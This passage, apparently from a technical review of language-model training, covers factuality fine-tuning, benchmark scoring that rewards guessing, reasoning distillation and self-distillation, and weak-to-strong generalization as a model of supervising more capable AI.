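The method worked even when the model was trained only on biographies of invented people. Its accuracy on real people was 45.3%, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. The biographies were shorter, averaging 16.0 claims instead of 20.8. They still contained roughly seven correct claims, but false claims fell from about 14 to 9. Training on the same invented people without the first step gave an accuracy of 15.4%. The gains were smaller on descriptions of medical topics (69.9% to 74.4%) and on short questions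 (46.4% to 47.9%).

Two further tests support the explanation. Liu and colleagues trained two new sets of fact weights on contradictory facts about the same invented people. Mira Telka, for example, was an astrophysicist in one set and an architect in the other. With either set in place, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time, though the weights for answering had never been trained with either. Without any fact weights, the model could answer only 4% of questions about the invented people in its training data, compared with 58% after training on them directly. So the weights for answering had learned how to answer without storing many of the facts.

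Prereq-Tune can also teach a model to abstain. For some invented people, Liu and colleagues left the facts out of the first step and used "I don't know" as the training answer in the second. This worked only slightly better than R-Tuning-style training. The model wrongly abstained on 33.6% of the real questions it knew the answer to, compared with 35.5% for the R-Tuning-style model, and both models abstained on about 85% of those they didn't know.

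### What later training does

Most chat models go through further training stages after supervised fine-tuning, and these stages can change how often the models guess. OLMo 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage, so the stages can be compared. The AppTek team tested the 7-billion-parameter copies, and also trained the same base model on their own human answers and on the Recall Rewrite versions.

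| OLMo 3 7B | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Supported share of claims (%) | WildHalu: supported share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 | 77.9 |
| Official, after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 | 76.6 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 | 78.5 |
| Human answers only | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3 | 77.9 |
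| Recall Rewrite only | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3 | 82.7 |

On biographies, the later stages did better than Recall Rewrite. They taught the model to refuse many requests, yet the total number of true claims rose slightly. On WildHalu they barely changed the supported share, and Recall Rewrite was about 4 points ahead. The official model also trained on different and more extensive data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The result was similar for the official chat version of Qwen 3 4B, which refused 243 biographies, almost as many as Recall Rewrite, but made 6,100 true claims, more than twice as many. Nobody has tested whether rewriting and later training together help more than either does alone.

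Preference training can increase factual errors. When Lin and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model to prefer more helpful answers, wrong claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0. They then started from the FLAME model and added preference pairs that favoured the more accurate answer. This version averaged 28.5 wrong claims and made more correct ones than the model trained for helpfulness alone.

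### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after all this training because the usual benchmarks reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

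Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64. A developer who chooses by score will pick the second model, and reinforcement learning with the same scoring will train a cautious model to guess too. This could undo the gains from rewriting the training answers.

The AppTek results contain a small example, an instruction-following test prompt for an essay on the 2000 American presidential election with the title in double angle brackets. The model trained on human answers wrongly called George W. Bush the incumbent president but passed, because the test checks only the format. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused and failed. In OLMo 3, though, reinforcement learning did not undo the caution that came from preference training, since refusals rose from 200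 to 229.

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and the model that guesses in the example above scores 64 − 36 = 28, while the cautious one keeps its 60. With a target of 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points.

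This rule gives the following approximate totals when applied to each claim in the AppTek results for Qwen 3 4B. Refusing every request would score zero.

| Training answers | Biographies, no penalty | Biographies, 1 point | Biographies, 3 points | WildHalu, no penalty | WildHalu, 1 point | WildHalu, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 5,100 | −3,900 | −21,900 | 8,100 | 5,600 | 700 |
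| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 5,000 | −1,100 | −13,400 | 8,100 | 6,200 | 2,500 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,600 | 600 | −3,400 | 6,200 | 5,000 | 2,700 |

With no penalty, Recall Rewrite comes last on both tests. With a penalty of one point, it is the best of the three on biographies but the worst on WildHalu, where it withholds too many true claims. With a penalty of three points, it is slightly ahead of UNIT<sub>cut</sub> on WildHalu, while on biographies all three models would score higher by refusing every request. None of them can adjust to a stated penalty, because the training answers fixed how cautious each one is.

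## Teaching reasoning from a stronger or better-informed model

A training answer that contains only facts the model knows may still include reasoning the model can't reproduce. Developers often train a small model on solutions from a larger one, which reasons better, or use a copy of the model being trained that has seen the solution. The copy has more information than the student but no more skill.

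### Style without accuracy

In 2023, many developers hoped to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this approach on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest model's score fell from 20 to 15 after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

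The largest model's score rose to 27 when it was trained on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one specific skill is much more feasible than matching all of ChatGPT's abilities. The test counts only exact matches, so some of this gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, and some of the earlier fall may come from learning to give long answers.

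Later projects used far more data to teach reasoning by imitation. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on a larger model's solutions to 400,000 prompts, and the smaller model reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard math competition problems. So a model can learn by imitating a much more skilled one, though very small models may need different solutions to learn from.

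Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One comparison was between short solutions and long ones that included second thoughts and checks. The other was between solutions written by a teacher model with 72 billion parameters and solutions written by one with 3 billion. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five maths tests.

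| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. Llama students showed the same pattern. The evidence that small students need small teachers is weaker. A single AIME problem moves these averages by 0.7 points, so only the smallest Qwen student clearly did better with the small teacher. The long and short solutions also came from different models, so length may not be the only reason their results differed.

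Mixing the two kinds of solution helped. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone. It scored 45.8 with one solution from the large teacher for every four from the small one. Li and colleagues tried several proportions and this one scored highest, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit of mixing. They also found that fine-tuning on long solutions or a large teacher's solutions changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "But" most, so here too the student's style shifted a great deal.

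### Solutions within the student's reach

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes a correct solution, which ends in the right answer, from a reachable one, in which every step is something the student might plausibly have written. For a student that can't multiply 47 by 86 in one step, "47 × 86 = 4,042" is correct but not reachable. The student may learn more from a solution that first works out 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282. Small differences in the probability of each step compound over a long solution. A student that gives each of 300 steps a probability of 0.999 would reproduce the whole solution 74% of the time, compared with 5% at 0.99 per step.

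The simplest way to choose among several correct solutions is to take the one the student already finds most probable, but the student learns little from a solution it would have written anyway. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) therefore proposes a score that combines how improbable each token is for the student with how high the student ranks it among possible tokens. A token can have a low probability and still be the student's second choice. The score predicted results after training better than earlier measures, though only for maths. *LARK* (2026) instead selects the solution that gives the student the most favourable training signal.

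*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the student is given the first part of a teacher's correct solution and makes several attempts to finish it. If the student can't continue from the teacher's intermediate steps, the solution probably doesn't suit it, however good it is. Selection can't help when none of the available solutions is suitable. The method in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) avoids this problem by editing the student's own drafts into training solutions.

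### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, the student writes every solution itself, so the training text automatically stays within its reach. Thinking Machines describes a version with four steps:

1. The student writes solutions to a batch of problems.
2. The teacher reads each solution and calculates the probability it would have given to every token the student wrote. It doesn't write anything.
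3. Each token gets a reward, $\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.
4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with high rewards more likely, and the next round begins with the updated student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. The reward averaged over the student's choices is the negative reverse KL divergence, so it is highest when the student matches the teacher in the situations the student reaches. The method judges each token given everything before it. In one example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that began the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

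On-policy distillation scores only tokens that the student writes, so it can't teach a step that the student would never try. Thinking Machines therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on the 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised the AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. Thinking Machines estimated that further supervised fine-tuning would have needed 9 times as much computation to reach that score, or 30 times if the teacher also had to write the solutions. This estimate extrapolates an existing trend to 2 million prompts. In actual runs by the Qwen team, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the same test after 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

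According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, distillation works only if teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student has not already encountered in training. A teacher can score higher than the student on tests without meeting these conditions.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

Foster and colleagues' proof that behaviour cloning is as good as any method in the worst case makes the success of on-policy distillation puzzling. Rohatgi and colleagues' work suggests one answer, that a small student can't represent a large teacher's policy exactly. But Thinking Machines actually used an 8-billion-parameter teacher with the same architecture as the student. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer another explanation, that the teacher makes random mistakes. They model it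 as

$$\pi^\star_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the error-free policy that the learner should match, $\nu$ is noise, and $\eta$ is the probability that noise chooses the action.

A recorded solution with $H$ steps is free of noise with probability $(1-\eta)^H$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and solutions have 1,000 steps, about one in 23,000 is free of noise. After the first error, the recording shows only how the teacher continues from a mistake. Sriraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case behaviour cloning needs a number of recordings that grows like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, and that any other method limited to recordings also needs exponentially many.

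On-policy training avoids this because the learner's own action determines what happens next. If the teacher makes a mistake at step 10, it spoils the label for step 10 but doesn't change the situation at step 11. The number of rounds needed for a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ is then roughly

$$\frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\eta)^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent. The number grows only with the square of the length.

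These results assume that the learner can represent the error-free policy and knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$, which is unrealistic. Sriraman and colleagues proved a guarantee for unknown noise that holds if, in addition, the error-free teacher always chooses the same action in the same situation and that action stays more likely than any single wrong one after the noise is added. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on length. If the teacher makes no mistakes, on-policy training loses its advantage.

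The experiments support NAIL, a variant of on-policy distillation, more than the ordinary form. In NAIL, the student always writes its most probable token during training instead of sampling. In one task, the student had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each step. The teacher had a 20% chance of error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing, probably because a student that samples also makes errors, after which the teacher's guidance is useless. With an error-free teacher, behaviour cloning learned fastest.

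Sriraman and colleagues made a 1-billion-parameter teacher choose its tokens so randomly that it solved none of the grade-school maths problems. Only NAIL with reverse KL taught the 270-million-parameter student anything. When the teacher chose its tokens normally, every on-policy method far outperformed behaviour cloning. The student was much smaller than the teacher in this test, so Rohatgi and colleagues' explanation could also apply.

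### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy distillation normally needs a second, more capable model. On-policy self-distillation replaces it with a frozen copy of the student that also sees a worked solution. The student writes an attempt $y$ at problem $x$. At each position, the copy reads the problem, the solution $c$ and the attempt so far, and gives probabilities for the next token. Training then reduces

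$$\sum_t D\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are.

On-policy self-distillation takes little compute. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model for 50 steps took about 2 GPU-hours, compared with 280 for reinforcement learning, which had to sample many long solutions. But the student must imitate a teacher that has seen information the student hasn't.

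The missing information matters most for thinking models, which reason at length. They try an approach, write something like "wait" or "maybe", then check their work or switch to another approach. These words are useful when a model is uncertain whether its last step was right. A teacher that can read the solution rarely needs them. Because of policy averaging, a student that copies this teacher chooses between plausible methods at random and no longer checks its choice.

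In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the change in the teacher. They gave a 7-billion-parameter thinking model 100 fairly hard problems and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express uncertainty.

| What the model sees besides the problem | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
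|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When given the full solution, the model wrote shorter answers and used uncertainty words less often, about 5 per thousand tokens instead of 14.

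Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its score on AIME 2024 fell only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written the answers without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution in view. The answers written with the solution in view were also much shorter, so the lack of uncertainty words may not be the only cause of the larger drop. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of those words by training models on their own reasoning with the expressions of uncertainty suppressed. One model's score on the same test fell from 50% to 30%, or from 15 problems to 9.

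The student may also learn to refer to something it can't see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering the Teacher* that trained students sometimes justified a step by citing a reference solution they didn't have. This resembles the hallucinations of a model that copies an employee who has read company rules the model hasn't seen.

### Harm to thinking models

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five thinking models and tested them on three maths competitions, and their scores all fell. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model lost only 0.8 points, and the other three lost 3.7 to 5.7 points.

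They contrast this with instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long phase of reasoning. Two such models improved by only 0.6 points each when trained on arithmetic puzzles instead. Of the two thinking models trained on the same puzzles, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6. The evidence that the method harms thinking models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps instruction-tuned ones.

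Showing the teacher the solution seems to cause the harm. On-policy distillation from a larger teacher that saw only the problem raised the smallest model's score from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the larger teacher also saw the solution, the score fell to 35.0%. The trained models did as well as before or better when they had to finish within 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but did worse when they could use more than 30,000. They had learned to write shorter answers and no longer benefited from extra tokens.

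Kaur and colleagues also found that showing the teacher the solution cut the share of positions with several plausible continuations from about 8% to 3.5%. Where the student reconsidered a step, an ordinary teacher raised the probability of words such as "wait", while the informed teacher lowered it.

The effect also depends on the subject. In chemistry, self-distillation improved results quickly while shortening answers. In maths, Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation lowered a thinking model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%. They suggest that confident reasoning works well when the test problems resemble a narrow set of training problems, but fails when the test problems are more varied.

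### How much the solution matters

If the teacher is useful because of the solution, a full solution should help more than the answer alone, and an unrelated solution shouldn't help. Li, Xue and colleagues tested this on five models, three of them thinking models. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, for two limits on the length of the student's attempts in training.

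| What the teacher saw | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The unrelated solution did about as well as the right one with the longer limit, and the bare answer did worst. In another test, wrong answers did no more harm than correct ones. Li, Xue and colleagues conclude that all the text the teacher reads, relevant or not, affects its probabilities.

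Kaur and colleagues found the opposite, that the bare answer did less harm than the full solution. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Li, Xue and colleagues give separate results for two of their thinking models, trained with the longer limit. The bare answer did almost as well as the full solution on both, scoring 35.1% against 35.3% on one and 57.6% against 58.8% on the other. Most of the damage from bare answers must therefore have come from the other three models, two of which were instruction-tuned. Kaur and colleagues tested only thinking models in this comparison. Their training attempts were also up to four times as long, and they used a different loss.

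The studies also differ in whether the student reasons at length during training. Qwen3 models can run with long reasoning on or off, and many experiments turn it on for the teacher and off for the student. The teacher then differs from the student even if it isn't shown a solution. If both have it on and the teacher sees only the problem, the two start out identical and the student has nothing to learn from the teacher.

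In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) used this to separate the two effects. For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote six versions of the supporting text, ranging from a bare answer to a full record of the reasoning. They also trained a student whose teacher saw none of these versions. The table shows their result for the full record alongside comparable results. All changes are in percentage points, measured with long reasoning turned on in the final test.

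| Experiment | Student's reasoning in training | Change with solution | Change without solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, average of three Qwen3 models | Long | −5.9 | – |
| Li, Xue and colleagues, same three models | Long | −2.8 | – |
| Li, Xue and colleagues, same three models | Short | +2.7 | +1.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, smallest Qwen3 model | Short | +2.4 | +1.8 |

When the student reasoned briefly in training, most of the gain came without any solution. Training seems to make it easier for the model to use abilities it already shows in long reasoning. When the student reasoned at length, the training signal came only from the solution, and the model got worse. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports the same contrast. Scores on three tests fell by 8 to 11 points when long reasoning was on in training, and by almost nothing when it was off.

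Zhang and colleagues also question whether reduced use of "wait" explains the harm. The informed teacher lowered the probability of such words whether the student's attempts were long or short, but only training on long attempts made the student worse. When they relaxed the training loss on these words, the student used them about as often as before. A polished solution was the most useful supporting text for this Qwen model, adding 1.3 points over training without a solution, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for testing six versions. In SmolLM3-3B, the full record added a clearer 2 points halfway through training.

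These differences are small given how much scores on such tests can vary. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) note that one question on a 30-question competition is worth more than 3 points, and that resampling a model's answers can move its score by up to 15 points. They add that even a random training signal can improve Qwen models' scores. The studies reduce this variation by averaging many answers, but most of their evidence comes from Qwen models.

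### What an informed teacher can and can't do

Seeing the solution makes the teacher much better at solving problems. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave three Qwen3 models problems that they had failed 12 times in a row. On new attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 1% without the solution and 64% with it. After reading an attempt that contained an error, it reached a valid solution 66% of the time without help and 88.5% with help.

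However, a teacher can work from the solution without noticing what the student did wrong. The three informed teachers recognised only 13% to 25.5% of the incorrect partial attempts when asked whether each attempt was correct so far. Two of them did worse with the solution than without it.

Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the teacher's probabilities help identify better reasoning. They had the student write four short continuations from just before a known error. They then chose either the continuation with the highest probability under the student or the one whose probability under the informed teacher was highest relative to its probability under the student. The student completed the chosen continuation four times.

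| Model's parameters | Solved, student's choice | Solved, informed teacher's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| 4 billion | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| 8 billion | 80.5% | 79.3% |

Only the smallest model's gain of 5.7 points is reliable, and even that gain did not appear on a second set of problems. It measures how well the teacher chooses rather than what the student learns from training.

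When used for training, teachers that saw only the problem often worked as well as informed ones or better. The difference was clearest when the teacher used long reasoning but the student did not use it in training or in the final test. Students of informed teachers were slightly ahead early in training, but by the end, students of uninformed teachers led by 15.2 points with 4 billion parameters and by 8.6 points with 8 billion.

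Solutions can still help if training uses them more carefully. Purified self-distillation discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution, and keeps its target close to what the original model would write. Qiu and Agarwal found that when both teacher and student used long reasoning, this method raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while the standard method lowered them by 1.9 to 3.6. A teacher without the solution would have taught the student nothing in this setting, so the gain must depend on the solution.

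Chen and colleagues instead adjust the teacher's internal activity to make it less likely to refer to the solution and more likely to reconsider its steps. Its students were more accurate than those of an ordinary informed teacher, and they reconsidered steps and cited solutions they couldn't see about as often as the original model did.

### Training the informed teacher and the student together

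In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) train the teacher as well as the student. They want to copy strong commercial agents, which show their actions but hide most of their reasoning. For example, a record might show that a customer service agent looked up a user by email address and then opened an order, but not why.

Their method, π-Distill, uses one set of weights for both roles. The teacher sees information $I$ from the stronger agent's record, and the student doesn't. The teacher attempts the task, producing a sequence of reasoning and actions $o$ that earns reward $R$. Its objective is

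$$J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\big[R(o)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

The penalty discourages the teacher from doing things the student would be unlikely to do, much as in the student-informed training of robots. The student learns from the same attempts:

$$J_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_S(o)}{\pi_T(o)}\,R(o)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

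Training maximises $\alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) J_{\text{student}}$. With $\alpha = 1$, only the teacher trains directly, though the student can still improve because they share weights. With $\alpha = 0$, the student learns from the teacher's current behaviour. Penaloza and colleagues found that training the teacher first and then the student worked less well. Models below the frontier often can't use the extra information at first, and once they can, their behaviour may be too far from the student's.

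The teacher received either the stronger agent's full actions, only the names of the tools it had used, or a hint that the model itself had written from the record. On travel planning and simulated customer service, π-Distill outperformed the usual method of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that method had access to the stronger agent's full reasoning. A version of on-policy self-distillation with an added reward outperformed the usual method only in some cases.

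These tasks differ from the maths experiments in two ways that may explain the better results. The reward depends on whether the student's behaviour works, so copying a confident manner isn't enough to earn it. The student can also use its tools to look up a fact it lacks, such as a customer's order number, as the stronger agent did.

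## Learners that know or can do more than the demonstrator

Imitation can hold back a learner that knows or can do more than the demonstrator. For example, a customer service agent that doesn't know an order number is right to look it up, but a learner that already has the number wastes a step by copying the lookup. Under some conditions, though, the learner ends up better than anyone it copied.

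### Knowledge that imitation leaves unused

Let $o$ be what both the demonstrator and the learner see, and let $k$ be a fact that only the learner knows. If the demonstrator had no other clue to $k$, her choices can't depend on it, so the behaviour cloning loss is lowest when

$$\pi(a \mid o, k) = \pi_{\text{demo}}(a \mid o)$$

The learner therefore asks questions as often as the demonstrator did, including questions it could have answered itself, and then acts as if it didn't know $k$. The learner is able to copy her exactly here, and doing so causes the problem. Test scores will also understate the learner's ability. If a clerk gets 60% of cases right, a model that could have got 95% right will score about 60% once it copies her answers and her mistakes.

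This mismatch usually does less harm than the opposite one. Suppose that in the earlier example, where using a calculator reduces the score by 0.1 points, the demonstrator is bad at arithmetic and always uses the calculator. A learner that is right 99% of the time unaided would average 0.99 points per question on its own but gets 0.9 by copying her, a loss of 0.09. When the demonstrator was better at arithmetic than the learner, the learner lost 0.6 points per question by copying her.

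"I don't know" answers can do more damage. Suppose an annotator answers 700 of 1,000 training questions and writes "I don't know" for the other 300. The model knows the answers to 600 of the 700 and 200 of the 300. It is therefore trained to say "I don't know" to 200 of the 800 questions it can answer and 100 of the 200 it can't. If the model can tell only whether it knows an answer, it will learn to refuse a quarter of the questions it can answer and attempt half of those it can't. If it can also tell which subjects the annotator was weak in, it will refuse mostly in those subjects, however well it knows them.

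Kang and colleagues' model also refused the wrong questions when the "I don't know" answers in its training set weren't matched to what it knew. Such refusals would add to the false refusals measured after Recall Rewrite, which at least tested what the model itself knew.

In the example, "I don't know" has a probability of only 25% on questions the model can answer correctly. A model that always gave its most probable reply would answer all of these questions.

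### Outvoting the demonstrators' mistakes

Always choosing the most probable action can even lift a learner above everyone it copied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, first proved that ordinary sampling can't do this. If $k$ demonstrators with policies $f_i$ contribute equally to every situation, the best imitator is their average, and its expected reward $R$ is

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

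The result changes when the learner samples at a low temperature, which makes probable actions even more probable. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling becomes a majority vote among the demonstrators.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position. The table shows how often the learner plays the best move when the other 60% split evenly between three mistakes, and when they all make the same mistake.

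| Temperature | Three different mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2% |

If the demonstrators share an error, low-temperature sampling makes the learner worse than they are.

Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of online chess games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others had limits of 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of about 1500. In games by the 1000 model, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

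The 1500 model did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, and they did find less variety in the positions common enough to compare. But two quite different training sets both produced models rated about 1500, so the limit may instead come from the network, which is small and isn't given the board position as input.

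*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested voting with invented facts. It simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. About 20 writers knew each fact and the others' errors were scattered, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. A model trained on the writers' texts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but did little better than the writers when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

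But people often share misconceptions, and then the right answer can be the most common one only if those who know it write about it more often than those who don't. Abreu and colleagues also simulated this case, with writers who each knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about the subjects they knew. With enough writers, the model came close to perfect accuracy. Its accuracy fell as the writers wrote more about other subjects.

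A model can also combine facts from different writers into an answer that none of them knew, though this proved harder. On questions that needed one fact from each of two writers' subjects, a model scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. It scored over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first.

### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

Majority voting needs many demonstrators, but a strong model can also surpass a single weak one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

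$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

With models from the GPT-4 family, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it when trained by the weakest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident, even when it disagrees with the label, raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% where the difference between student and supervisor was largest.

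The student outperforms its supervisor only because it doesn't copy the supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the labels should reproduce the supervisor's errors and give a PGR of zero. In practice, students with a much weaker supervisor often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that, for a well-trained model, the true rule is simpler to fit than the supervisor's misreading of it. If so, the student should gain less when the supervisor's errors also follow a simple rule.

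Pre-training therefore matters a great deal. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with hundreds of students, which were snapshots of two models saved at different points in pre-training. The students had about 7 billion parameters and the supervisors about 1 billion. Roughly the first 15 of one model's 154 snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Later snapshots did beat it, but the gains eventually levelled off.

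Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out exactly when the student wins in a simple case, with squared errors and a student limited to linear combinations of fixed features. The supervisor's error splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't. The student inherits the first part, filters out the second, and adds its own unavoidable error $A$:

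$$\text{supervisor's error} = e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{student's error} = e_{\text{in}} + A$$

So the student's error is lower than the supervisor's only if $e_{\text{out}} > A$. If the supervisor's error is 5 and $A$ is 1, the student's error is 3 when it can represent 2 of the 5, and 6 when it can represent all of it. In general, we can't tell which case applies from unlabelled data alone, so we need some correct answers. A large neural network can probably represent nearly any error a small one makes, so for language models the gain must depend more on which errors are hard for the student to learn.

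A student also seems to gain less when its errors are similar to its supervisor's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students on their supervisors' labels, using 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks each. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the supervisors, already fine-tuned for the tasks, scored 79.2%. The correlation between error similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones make more similar mistakes. If that continues, there will be less to gain from training one model on another's labels.

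Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Their student models had already read a lot of human-level work on the same kinds of task, but nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to read. A future model will also probably have learned very well how people think, so it may copy human errors more easily than these students copied a small model's errors.

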